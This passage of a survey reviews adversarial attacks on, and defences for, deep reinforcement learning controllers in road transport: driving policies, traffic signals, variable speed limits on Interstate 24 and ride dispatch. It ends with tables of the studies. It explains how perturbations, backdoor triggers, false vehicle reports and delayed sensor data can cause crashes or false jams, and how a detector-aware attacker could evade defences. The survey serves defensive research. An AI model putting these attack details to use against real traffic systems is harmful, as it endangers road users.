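estimated speed = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄, where the weights add up to 1

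A fixed rule then moves the car's own speed towards this estimate. The attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, depending on its source, and tries to maximise (gap − ideal gap)². The car learns to choose the weights that minimise it.

The radio message is normally the most accurate source. When the attacker could alter only that message, the car learned to rely more on the other three sources, and the error in the gap disappeared within 100 seconds. When the attacker could alter all four, the error came close to 10 metres. Weighting can't solve this problem, because if all four readings are 0.4 metres per second too high, any average is too. The speed rule also ignores the gap, so a small constant error in speed keeps changing the gap. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest correcting for the gap as well.

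The learned weights did better than a Kalman filter, a standard method that weights each source by its normal accuracy. The attacker learned alongside the car and could adapt to the defence, so this was a tougher test than most. But the study did not include a run without an attacker, when relying less on the most accurate source would probably be a disadvantage.

### An attacker that only wants a crash

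Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a driver for the kind of left turn that Fan and others had attacked earlier, again in SUMO and with the same kind of readings. Their method, IGCARL, also rewards the attacker only for crashes. The rewards at each step are

driver: speed / 15 − (1 if it crashes, otherwise 0)

attacker: 1 if the driver crashes, otherwise 0

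In IGCARL, the attacker's and driver's rewards don't add up to zero, so the game is general-sum. The attacker earns nothing for slowing the car. In a zero-sum version, holding the car at half speed for two steps would earn the attacker as much as a crash, not counting the rewards the driver loses after crashing.

Many earlier methods train against attackers that look only for the most harmful false reading at the current time step. IGCARL's attacker is a SAC policy that plans over the whole turn. As in the earlier attack, it picks a target acceleration for the car. A white-box method much like PGD then finds the false readings in 50 small steps.

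Training on false readings can also spoil a driver's response to true ones. IGCARL therefore adds two constraints:

- average attacker's Q-value for the driver's action on true readings ≤ 0.01
- average of (action on true readings − action on false readings)² ≤ 0.01

The attacker's Q-value estimates the risk that an action leads to a crash. The first constraint keeps this value low on true readings to protect normal driving, and the second limits how far false readings can change the action. Training puts more weight on a constraint while the driver violates it and less once the driver satisfies it.

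The table gives the share of 200 test episodes in which the car completed the turn without crashing. DARRL is an earlier adversarial training method with a short-sighted attacker.

| Driver | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
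| FNI-RL | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues claim that IGCARL improves the success rate by "at least 27.9%" over the best existing methods. That figure is the relative gain over DARRL at ε = 0.05, which amounts to 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.03 the relative gain is 30.1 per cent, but at ε = 0.01 IGCARL does slightly worse than DARRL and ordinary SAC. In tests with different amounts of traffic, its lead over DARRL at ε = 0.05 is about 10 per cent.

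In the last two columns, both DARRL and IGCARL did better against an attack budget of 0.05 than against one of 0.03. An attacker with the larger budget should never do less harm to the same driver, because they can use every false reading that the smaller budget allows. Either the drivers in the two columns were trained differently, or the attack at 0.05 was weaker than it could have been. If the attack was weaker, 87.2 per cent overstates how well IGCARL would do against the best attack.

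The paper doesn't report whether the researchers trained a new attacker against the driver after its training had finished. This would be the natural way to test the defence against an attacker who knows it, and Gleave and colleagues attacked their simulated robots in this way. A driver that has learned to beat the attacker it trained against may still lose to a different one.

IGCARL's cost without an attack is small. Its average speed was 12.57 metres per second, about 4 per cent below that of the fastest driver. (The paper puts the difference at 2.5 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.)

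### Cars that share what they see

An attack on one cooperating car can affect the others, because its false observations can enter their decisions. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) trained three cars to drive through a junction in the CARLA simulator. All three use the same PPO-based policy. Each receives a camera image, five numbers about its own driving, such as speed and distance from the centre of the road, and a summary of what the other two observe.

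The method, R-CCMARL, gives the cars an explicit measure of risk. For two cars on crossing paths, it compares the periods that each would spend in the area where they could collide:

risk = time when both are there / time from the first arrival to the last departure

If one car would be there from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, the risk is 1/3. The cars learn to earn reward while keeping this risk low over the whole trip. A further term penalises any difference between a car's decisions on true and false images. Unlike in IGCARL, the cars act on the true images during training, and the false ones are used only for this comparison.

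The attack alters the images in 20 gradient steps with ε = 0.1, pushing the car towards full throttle and the wrong steering direction. The table shows the average success rate of the three cars over 50 episodes. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, and ERNIE is another robust training method.

| Method | T-junction, no attack | T-junction, all attacked | Crossroads with traffic, no attack | Crossroads with traffic, all attacked |
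|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 81% | 13% | – | – |
| R-CCMARL without the robust training | 97% | 52% | – | – |
| ERNIE | – | – | 74% | 24% |
| R-CCMARL | 98% | 84% | 79% | 52% |

Robust training did not measurably reduce performance at the T-junction when there was no attack. Much of the protection came from the risk measure alone, which raised success under attack from 13 to 52 per cent. At the crossroads, even the best cars failed in about a fifth of cases without an attack, so none of them was ready for use on real roads.

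An attack on one car can also harm another. When the attacker targeted only the third car, the second car's success rate under MAPPO fell from 66 to 10 per cent, although its own camera was untouched. Under R-CCMARL, it fell from 94 to 88 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether false shared information caused these drops or whether the third car simply drove badly and got in the way.

The test used the same attack method as the training, so it gives little evidence about an attacker who adapts, who might, for example, make the car brake in the middle of the junction. The attack also left the five numbers unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that this didn't distort the results, because MAPPO received the same numbers and still failed. But a car could learn from robust training to rely on inputs that the attacker never changes, much as the home battery controller came to rely on its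 clock. Giving the car false speed readings would test for this.

R-CCMARL also uses a control barrier function, a condition from control theory that is meant to keep the cars out of dangerous states. In conventional control, this condition can guarantee safety when the engineers know how the car moves. In R-CCMARL, a neural network estimates the danger, so the condition is only as reliable as that estimate.

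### Filters in front of the network

Retraining a controller takes time, and an operator who bought it from someone else may not be able to do it. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, leave the network alone and clean its input instead. Their driver is a DQN in highway-env with 25 inputs. Each observation goes through three filters:

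- The first adds a little random noise, which may disrupt a carefully chosen perturbation.
- An autoencoder, trained on 5,000 normal observations, reconstructs the readings.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the main patterns in which normal readings vary together and discards the rest.

The DQN then receives the average of the three results. The attack is FGSM, and the table gives averages over 100 episodes.

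| | Motorway reward | Motorway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filters | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filters | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Attack, autoencoder only | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Attack, PCA only | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

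The average of the three filters did far better than any single filter. This may be because each filter also distorts the true readings in its own way, and averaging partly cancels these distortions. That is more likely than the average removing more of the false part of a reading. Adding noise doesn't remove the false part, so even if the other two filters removed it completely, a third of it would remain in the average, and the autoencoder alone should have done better than all three together.

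If so, the filters might also make the car drive worse when there is no attack. Mohan and colleagues don't report the filtered driver's score without an attack, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

The researchers also calculated the false readings from the DQN's gradients alone, as if the readings would reach the network unchanged by the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate the gradient through all three, because the autoencoder is a neural network and PCA is linear. For the random noise, the attacker would need to average over many draws, as Pan and colleagues did with random crops and rotations for their printed patterns. The researchers plan to try stronger attacks such as PGD, but unless those attacks account for the filters, they won't show whether the filters would stop an attacker who knows about them.

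### Detection from the network's internal activations

Detectors that examine a network's activations failed to find the backdoors planted in training. False readings sent to a network without a backdoor may be easier to detect, because they can produce activation patterns that never occur in normal driving. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tested this on a PPO driver in highway-env (*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*).

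Eleven off-the-shelf anomaly detectors were trained on the activations of the driving agent's two hidden layers, recorded at 500 moments of normal driving. The training data included no attacks. At each decision, a detector scores how unusual the activations are, and if the score passes a threshold, a "failsafe" action replaces the agent's choice.

The attacks used PGD to make the car keep braking, keep accelerating, or change lanes back and forth. Nine of the eleven detectors had an area under the curve of 0.99 or 1.00 against all three attacks. This area is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

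These figures are for the largest perturbation, which had a total length (L2) of 3.0 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. If the driver receives four numbers for each of five vehicles, each number typically changes by 0.67, or two-thirds of its range. Changes that large should be easy to detect.

Pintor and colleagues also report that one of the best detectors prevented the crashes caused by the attacks. They set its threshold so that it also raised an alarm in 10 per cent of normal moments, and they ended each episode at the first alarm, as if the car had stopped safely in the emergency lane. By that measure, a detector that always raised the alarm immediately would prevent every crash.

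The false alarms would be a serious problem in normal use. Episodes lasted up to 40 steps, and if false alarms were independent, only about 1.5 per cent (0.9⁴⁰) of normal 40-step trips would finish without one. In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, so more trips would finish without one, but a car that kept pulling over would still be useless.

The detector assumes that an attacker cares only about the car's action. An attacker who knew about it could look for false readings that minimise

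loss for the wanted action + c × detector's score

where c sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The attacker might have to accept less control over the car in return. The experiments didn't include this attack, so they show that the detector can recognise new attacks but not that it can withstand one designed against it.

### Checking reports against physics

Checks against physical limits, such as the limit on queue growth suggested for the Cologne junction, assume that the attacker makes sudden or extreme changes. Comparing several sources, as the car-following system does, assumes that the attacker can't alter them all at once.

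Ferdowsi and colleagues also cite a check on the radio signal itself. The signal's angle of arrival shows the sender's direction, and its Doppler shift, a small change in frequency, shows how fast the sender is approaching. An attacker who used a parked transmitter to imitate a car approaching at 20 metres per second would fail the Doppler test.

This check seems well suited to false reports at traffic signals, because ten invented cars would all transmit from the same place. But cars queuing in a straight lane are all stationary and in nearly the same direction from the junction, so an attacker who stopped in that lane and invented a queue behind her could pass both tests. With cooperative perception, the invented cars wouldn't need to transmit.

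### Guarantees for a single decision

Robustness certificates replace testing against particular attacks with a mathematical bound. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied one to a DQN that steers a robotic vehicle around pedestrians. The designer chooses a limit ε for each input, such as 0.3 metres for a position. The controller then assumes that the true state could be anywhere within those limits of the observed one. For each action it calculates a lower bound:

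Q_L(s, a) ≤ Q(s′, a) for every state s′ within ε of the observation s

The certified controller chooses the action with the highest Q_L, the lower bound on an action's Q-value when the observation may be wrong by up to a set limit. Suppose steering left has a Q-value of 0.9 at a pedestrian's reported position, but the value could be as low as −0.1 if the pedestrian is really somewhere else within the limit. Steering right has a Q-value of 0.7, which could fall no lower than 0.5. An ordinary DQN would steer left, while the certified controller would steer right.

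To find the bound, the method passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network. Each unit of the network outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the range of z is entirely positive or entirely negative, the output is simple to calculate. If z could lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the method encloses the output between two straight lines:

¾z ≤ output ≤ ¾(z + 1)

At z = 3, for example, these lines give 2.25 and 3, and the true output is 3. The lines never exclude the true output, but they leave some slack, so the final bound can be too pessimistic. If every input has its own limit, the result is

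Q_L = value of the final lower line at the observation − (ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + …)

where each A is the slope for one input. The term in brackets has the same form as the effect of FGSM on the delivery van. There it was an approximation of what one attack achieves, whereas here it is part of a bound that no attack within the limits can break. Finding the exact minimum would take too long for a moving robot. According to Lütjens and colleagues, the method they build on is 33 to 14,000 times faster for small networks, and its bounds have been within 10 per cent of the exact ones.

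In simulation, the robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 headings. False positions sharply increased collisions for the ordinary DQN, and the certified controller had fewer collisions as the designers raised ε. The test attacker assumed that it faced an ordinary DQN. The collision results depend on what the attacker knows, although the bound doesn't. An attacker who knew the certified controller's rule could look for false positions that make the robot's caution harmful, for example by sending it on long detours.

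The caution also leads to worse choices when nobody attacks. In the example above, the robot would give up the better route on the left even if the reported position were correct. A larger ε protects against larger falsifications of the reported position but makes such choices more common.

The bound covers the network's estimate of the return, which may differ from the return the robot will get. The 2019 study assumes that training found the correct Q-values. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extends the method and states that its Q-values are a network's approximations.

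Even correct Q-values would not turn this into a guarantee for a whole trip. A Q-value is valid only if the controller sees the true state from the next step onwards and follows its normal policy. Under a continuing attack, the controller sees false readings at every step and follows the cautious rule instead. Everett and colleagues describe using Q-values as a first step towards accounting for how each action affects later inputs.

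Small errors can also add up. If a certificate guaranteed that no single decision could move a car more than 5 centimetres off course, 30 decisions could still move it 1.5 metres. Similarly, in the left-turn test that Fan and colleagues show in detail, the drivers other than IGCARL crashed after 15 to 20 steps, following several small changes to their actions that did no immediate harm. Among the baselines, TD3's actions were the least sensitive to small input changes, yet it completed only 5.3 per cent of turns under the strongest attack.

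To certify a whole trip, engineers would need to calculate every state the car could reach after the first decision, then use that set as the starting point for the second, and so on. This requires a reliable model of the car and everyone else on the road, and the set may soon grow so large that it includes a crash even when no attack could cause one.

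## What simulations show about real roads

Almost every attack described so far took place in a simulator, where the researchers decided what the controller could check and who could intervene. Reinforcement learning also controls some real traffic, and the deployed systems have protections that most of the systems attacked in simulation lacked.

### What the simulators leave out

SUMO moves each vehicle by simple rules for following and changing lanes, and it can give the controller exact speeds and positions. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Flow as a package that connects traffic simulation software of this kind with DRL libraries. CARLA renders a three-dimensional scene, so a driving agent can learn from camera images. Highway-env is much simpler and offers short driving tasks, such as the lane-changing, merging, intersection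 and two-way road tasks used in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021).

| Often missing | In the simulated attacks | On a real road |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | The policy receives a finished list of positions and speeds, or images from a camera | A car may compare several sensors, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one |
| Message authentication | The controller accepts whatever arrives | Signed messages identify the sender, though a genuine sender can still lie |
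| Fallback controller | The policy's command usually goes straight to the car or signal | Emergency braking or a fixed rule may override it |
| Human intervention | Nobody is watching | A driver or operator may take over if there is time |

Most of these gaps come from the experiments, not the software. For example, CARLA can simulate several sensors at once, and Irfan and colleagues wrote their own rule to stop fake cars from blocking real ones.

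The gaps in the table mostly make attacks look more dangerous than they would be on real roads, but the effect of simplified traffic is harder to judge. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to smooth stop-and-go waves in a one-lane simulator, then tested it with lane changes. Other drivers moved into the spaces it left, and the smoothing became weaker. On the one-lane ring in *Stop-and-Go*, nobody can overtake a car that brakes for no reason, so the simulation may exaggerate the resulting jam.

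Simulated cars can crash because of a badly designed reward, even without an attack. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the simulated cars in their first version crashed to avoid further penalties. A study of attacks therefore has to give the collision rate without an attack, so that readers can tell whether the attack caused the crashes.

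A little evidence suggests that training against an adversary helps a policy work outside the simulator. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Chalaki and colleagues that extended earlier experiments on a scaled testbed. In that work, a policy trained against an adversary did better than one trained with random noise.

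### Variable speed limits on Interstate 24

The same team runs the clearest example of DRL on a public road. A learned policy began setting the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville on 8 March 2024, and was still doing so a year later, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*. All the gantries use the same network, which the team trained with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, in a simulator with only eight gantries.

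Every 30 seconds, each gantry's controller receives five numbers: the traffic speed and road occupancy from its own radar, the same two from the next radar upstream, and the limit that the next gantry downstream intends to show. It chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Fixed rules then restrict or correct the choice:

- A gantry may show at most 10 mph more than the next one downstream, so drivers approaching a jam slow down in steps.
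- If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 on a crowded road, a guard adjusts the limit to the measured speed.
- No gantry may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- A single high limit between two lower ones comes down.

The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before it posts them.

These rules would make it much harder to hide a jam than to invent one. To hide a jam, an attacker would make the radar report free-flowing traffic. But if the next gantry downstream correctly shows 30, the gantry before it can't show more than 40. To get 70 at the back of the jam, the attacker would have to falsify the readings for four gantries in a row. To invent a jam, the attacker would need to get only one gantry to show 30. That would force the next three upstream down to at most 40, 50 and 60, so the rule that protects drivers from sudden changes would spread the false slowdown over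 about a mile and a half.

The guard that compares the limit with the measured speed could correct a command altered just after it left the network, but not a false radar reading, because it uses the same reading. Averaging the speeds over 90 seconds before they reach the controller gives some protection. If two genuine 30-second reports give 65 mph and a false one gives 5 mph, the average is 45 mph when all three count the same number of vehicles. But reports with more vehicles get more weight, so an attacker who could also falsify the vehicle count would have more influence.

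People might also notice a false jam. Some staff at the traffic centre treat unexpected speed limits as a sign of an incident and check the nearby cameras, but this takes time. The learned controller responded to real incidents in under a minute on average, while the centre's own records of them began more than nine minutes after the incidents started. The controller would probably respond quickly to a false jam too.

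Zhang and colleagues say that the policy controls the speed limits without intervention from the guards up to 98 per cent of the time, excluding gantries with lower legal maximums. With all gantries included, the figure is 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. These figures do not measure protection against attack.

None of the attack studies covered so far attacked this controller. The closest are the false-data tests on ramp meters and on the four Minnesota junctions. But Zhang and colleagues published the deployed algorithm with its inputs and outputs from one morning peak, so anyone could alter the recorded readings and see which speed limits the gantries would have shown. That test would not show how drivers respond, which matters because the team expected few of them to comply and trained the policy with a compliance rate of 5 per cent.

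### One hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 to smooth stop-and-go waves. A central server sent each car a target speed over the mobile network, and software in the car determined how the car used it. The design allowed this software to use DRL, among other methods.

The DRL version, which Jang and colleagues trained with PPO, controls the car only by changing two settings of the ordinary cruise control, the maximum speed and the following distance, which a driver would normally set with buttons. Its inputs include the car's speed and recent accelerations, the target speed, the current settings and whether a vehicle is within about 80 metres. The team left out the distance to that vehicle so that the controller would work on more types of car. The manufacturer's system still measures that distance and controls the braking,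 so a false target speed could slow the car but should not make it hit the car ahead.

*Stop-and-Go* is the attack study closest to the real deployment, since its victim is also a car that dissolves jams. Its backdoor trigger uses three numbers, but the deployed controller receives only one of them, the car's own speed, so the backdoor would not work on that controller without changes. An attacker could instead use a pattern of target speeds as the trigger, and would then not need to drive in front of the victim.

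The server is an obvious thing to attack because every car depends on it. According to Lee and colleagues, it combines commercial traffic data, which arrives about three minutes late, with the speed and position that each car reports every second. The DRL controller earned less reward the further it was from the target speed, so it learned to follow that speed. One car's false reports might therefore affect the other cars, but neither *Stop-and-Go* nor the other attacks on driving described earlier tested this.

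The controller also has its own weak point because it switches between two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. Jang and colleagues found in simulation that the low-speed network did well in stop-and-go waves but cut the average speed of free-flowing traffic from about 72 to 52 mph. If someone briefly falsified the car's speed reading on an open road, the low-speed network could take over and might slow the car to below 60 mph. That network could then remain active after the false readings stopped.

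Lichtlé and colleagues describe a different version, which sets the acceleration directly and has an explicit failsafe. It calculates

time to collision = gap / (1.13 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

with speeds in metres per second. If the denominator is positive and the result is 6 seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s² whatever the network's output. At the centre of the crash trigger in *Stop-and-Go*, the formula gives about 0.7 seconds, so the failsafe would override the backdoor. It would also brake in that ring's normal traffic, where the cars are 5 metres apart and the result is about 3.3 seconds, so a fair test would need more space between the cars. The failsafe works against a backdoor because the readings are genuine. An attacker who falsified the gap could deceive the network and the failsafe together.

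Lichtlé and colleagues also report that their controller still works without information about traffic further ahead. This is little evidence of how it would handle false information, because software can detect a missing report and switch to a default.

### Ride-hailing dispatch

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft uses reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a dispatch algorithm that DiDi put into full use in one major international city. In earlier trials against the existing method, the algorithm raised drivers' total income and the share of completed trips in larger cities.

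DiDi's algorithm learns from live trip requests and assignments, without first training on historical data. It uses temporal-difference learning, and updates its estimates much like the Q-table method that Slooff and colleagues attacked. However, it estimates the value of each state instead of each action. This method doesn't require a neural network, so the system may not count as DRL.

Outsiders could corrupt the dispatch algorithm's training with false data, as they could with a traffic signal that keeps learning after it is installed. If each update moved an estimate a tenth of the way toward the new value, as in that Q-table, a false trip that raised the reward by 10 would raise the estimate by 1, and genuine trips would gradually pull it back. The algorithm smooths its rewards, which should limit the damage from a single false one, and so should a separate matching step that combines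 several weighted factors before it assigns a driver. The search for attacks on ride-hailing dispatch mentioned earlier found none, so nobody may have measured how many false requests an attack would need.

### Attacks that do not need DRL

False vehicle reports can also disrupt traffic signals that don't use DRL. The fake cars that Irfan and colleagues simulated worked against a signal controlled by a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues (2018) and Huang and colleagues (2021, a different team from the one behind the Atari experiments) also studied falsified data in connected-vehicle signal control without DRL. A city that replaced its DRL controller with a conventional one would still have to secure the channel through which vehicles report.

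Official publications describe attacks on transport systems in general. *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025), a survey funded by the U.S. Department of Transportation, begins with a list of documented incidents. Attackers have broken into signal networks through unsecured connections and changed the timing of the lights. False GPS positions and Sybil attacks have made Google Maps and Waze send drivers on detours. Some entries are demonstrations by researchers, such as taking remote control of a car's steering and brakes. The list doesn't identify any of the attacked systems as a DRL controller.

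The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Implementation of Cybersecurity Measures to Intelligent Transportation Systems Reduced Crashes* (2025) summarises another survey and doesn't mention an attack on a DRL controller either. These omissions are weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because neither document is a register of incidents and an operator could easily mistake false data for a broken sensor.

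### What to compare an attack with

Many attack studies report only how much worse the victim performs than it did before the attack. Consider three signal controllers at the same junction, with invented figures:

| Controller | Average wait, true data | Average wait, false data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL | 10 s | 20 s | 100% |
| Rule that responds to queues | 24 s | 36 s | 50% |
| Fixed timing | 30 s | 30 s | 0% |

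The DRL controller suffers the largest percentage increase, yet drivers wait least with it even during the attack. A study that tested only this controller would report that the attack doubled the wait, and a reader might conclude that the city should go back to fixed timing. If the false data raised the DRL wait to 40 seconds instead, fixed timing would be better during the attack. Over a year, the DRL controller would still have the shorter average wait unless the attack lasted for more than two-thirds of the time. (Averages are less useful for a car, where a single crash can outweigh years of smoother driving.)

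Comparing an attack with random noise shows whether the attacker's calculations make it more effective. The noise has to follow the same limits as the attack. If the attacker can only add vehicles, for instance, the noise should also only add vehicles, and about as many on average.

A study also needs to attack several trained controllers, because the same training program can produce quite different ones. Lichtlé and colleagues repeated each training experiment with four to eight random starting points, since some of their controllers got stuck on poor solutions. A researcher who attacked one of the poor controllers would learn little about the one an engineer would install.

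Traffic levels matter for the same reason. The low-speed network from the 100-car trial improved simulated fuel economy by 18 to 23 per cent in stop-and-go waves but made free-flowing traffic much slower. Testing the controller in only one of these conditions would give misleading results, even without an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison in Nashville by running the learned speed-limit controller and the older rule-based one in parallel on the same radar data, with only the learned one connected to the gantries. They counted how often each chose 30 mph for drivers about to meet traffic slower than that. The learned controller did so 88.6 per cent of the time and the older one 74.4 per cent. The same set-up would work for an attack study if both controllers received the same false readings.

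These rates come from a separate network of 276 roadside cameras. The learned controller's score rose to 98.0 per cent when it was judged by the same radar data it used as input. The error from judging a controller by its own input could be much larger in an attack study, because falsified radar data would make a wrong speed limit look correct.

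## Which algorithms and input types have been tested

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little research on attacks against DRL in transport, especially against systems that don't take images as input. This is no longer true for cars and traffic signals, where controllers that take numerical input are now attacked more often than those that take images. It is still true for vehicle energy management, which Wang and colleagues were studying. Since then, only Yan and Sun appear to have attacked a DRL powertrain controller, and nobody appears to have attacked a DRL scheduler for vehicle charging.

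### What counts as a test

The table below lists studies in which researchers deliberately interfered with a controller that had learned, or was still learning, a road-transport task by deep reinforcement learning. Papers about defences count if they include an attack on such a controller. A follow-up that repeats the same attack on the same controller does not count again.

The rule matters because many lists of attacks mix different kinds of target systems. Saleh and colleagues compare their attack with seven earlier ones on traffic signals, but only four of the seven were clearly attacks on DRL systems.

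An algorithm named in a paper may be the attacker's rather than the victim's. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), for example, uses PPO to train an attacker that decides when to disturb a driving policy and which action to push it towards. The table gives only the victim's algorithm.

Two other studies from 2026 each test attacks on several algorithms. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library that runs the same attacks and defences on DQN, PPO and SAC. One of the test tasks is motorway driving in highway-env.

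Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attack drivers in CARLA that receive a camera image together with numbers for speed and planned route. Their attacker doesn't invent any data. At moments it chooses, it replaces either the image or the numbers with the version from ten steps earlier, so the car combines a current picture with an old speed, or the reverse. Software that merges sensor data usually checks that the timestamps nearly agree:

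|timestamp of the image − timestamp of the numbers| ≤ tolerance

This check covers only the label on each message, so an attacker who can hold back a message and relabel it would pass. The experiments skip this step and swap the data directly.

A dash in the table leaves the study out of the count for that column.

| Study | Year | Task | Victim | Input | Attacker's access | Point of attack | Test bed |
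|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | Van engine use | DQN | State vector | White-box, queries, surrogate | Observation | Vehicle model |
| Yan and Sun | 2024 | Hybrid car | PPO variant | State vector | – | Observation | Vehicle model |
| Qu, Tang and Ma | 2021 | Signals | – | V2I report | Black-box | Message | – |
| Haydari and colleagues | 2021 | Signals | – | V2I report (one test) | White-box, black-box | Observation, message | Simulator |
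| Xu and colleagues | 2023 | Signals | – | State vector | White-box | Observation | – |
| *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* | 2023 | Signals | – | – | Training | Backdoor | – |
| *Analyzing Robustness of the Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Ramp Metering Applications* | 2023 | Ramp meters | – | – | – | Observation | – |
| Ren and colleagues (critical states) | 2024 | Signals | Multi-agent | – | Black-box | Observation | Simulator |
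| Ren and colleagues (reward) | 2024 | Signals | – | – | Black-box | Reward | – |
| Li, Zhu and Feng | 2025 | Signals | – | V2I report | Black-box | Message | – |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Signals | – | – | – | Observation | – |
| Stern and Kiani | 2026 | Signals | DQN | State vector | Black-box | Observation | Simulator |
| Saleh and colleagues | 2026 | Signals | PPO | V2I report | Surrogate, white-box | Message | SUMO |
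| Ferdowsi and colleagues | 2018 | Car following | – | State vector | – | Observation | Simulator |
| Behzadan and Munir | 2019 | Driving | – | – | Black-box | Hostile car | TORCS |
| Wang, Sarkar and colleagues | 2020 | Traffic smoothing | DDPG | State vector | Training | Backdoor | SUMO |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | 2021 | Driving | Actor-critic | Image | White-box | Surroundings | CarRacing |
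| Pan and colleagues | 2022 | Driving | DQN | Image | White-box, queries, surrogate | Observation, surroundings | TORCS, toy robot |
| Yu and Liu | 2022 | Driving | DQN variant | – | Training | Backdoor | Simulator |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 2023 | Lane following | PPO | Image | Training | Observation, reward | Duckietown |
| Wu, Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | Overtaking | SAC | Image | Black-box | Action | CARLA |
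| Zhang, Azad and colleagues | 2023 | Lane changing | DQN, DDPG | State vector | Queries | Observation | highway-env |
| Fan, Lei and colleagues | 2024 | Left turn | PPO, SAC, TD3, FNI-RL | State vector | Gradients | Observation | SUMO |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 2025 | Driving | PPO | State vector | Black-box | Hostile cars | highway-env |
| Wu, Lou and colleagues | 2025 | Path tracking | SAC and another | Image; state vector | – | Action | CARLA |
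| Fan, Wei and colleagues | 2025 | Left turn | PPO, SAC, TD3 and others | State vector | White-box | Observation | SUMO |
| Wang, Wang and Aouf | 2025 | Junction | Multi-agent PPO | Image and numbers | White-box | Observation | CARLA |
| Mohan, Rößle and colleagues | 2025 | Driving | DQN | State vector | White-box | Observation | highway-env |
| Pintor and colleagues | – | Driving | PPO | State vector | White-box | Observation | highway-env |
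| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | 2026 | Driving | – | – | – | Observation | – |
| Xiong and Chang | 2026 | Driving | PPO, SAC, DARRL | Image and numbers | Black-box | Observation (delay) | CARLA |
| Mohan and colleagues | 2026 | Driving | DQN, PPO, SAC | State vector | White-box | Observation | highway-env |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | Routing | POMO | Customer map | White-box | Customers | Generated tasks |
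| Liu, Wu and colleagues | 2026 | Routing | Neural solvers | Customer map | – | Customers | Generated tasks |
| Ergu and colleagues | 2024 | Radio capacity | PPO | State vector | White-box | Observation | Emulator data |

Of the 35 studies listed, 19 concern driving, 11 traffic signals or ramp meters, two powertrains, two routing and one radio capacity. Thirty are dated after 2020. The list is not exhaustive, so every count from it is a minimum. The attacker alters observations in 21 studies and the controller's commands in only two. Pan and colleagues ran the only physical test, on a toy robot.

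### The algorithms

A study that attacks several algorithms appears on several lines here.

| Victim | Studies |
|---|---|
| PPO and variants | 11 |
| DQN and variants | 7 |
| SAC | 6 |
| DDPG or TD3 | 4 |
| Several controllers trained together | At least 2 |
| Transformer-type network | At least 1 |
| Distributional, model-based or offline learner | 0 |

PPO has been tested most often, probably more because it is popular than because it is especially vulnerable. Ready-made versions also make it convenient to attack. Saleh and colleagues and Mohan and colleagues both used the version in Stable-Baselines3, a public collection of DRL programs.

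These counts come mostly from driving studies, because the table lists an algorithm for only two of the 11 signal studies. The two clear multi-agent cases are the signals that Ren and colleagues attacked and the three cars that Wang, Wang and Aouf trained together. Stern and Kiani's tests on four junctions and Haydari and colleagues' network tests also involve several signals.

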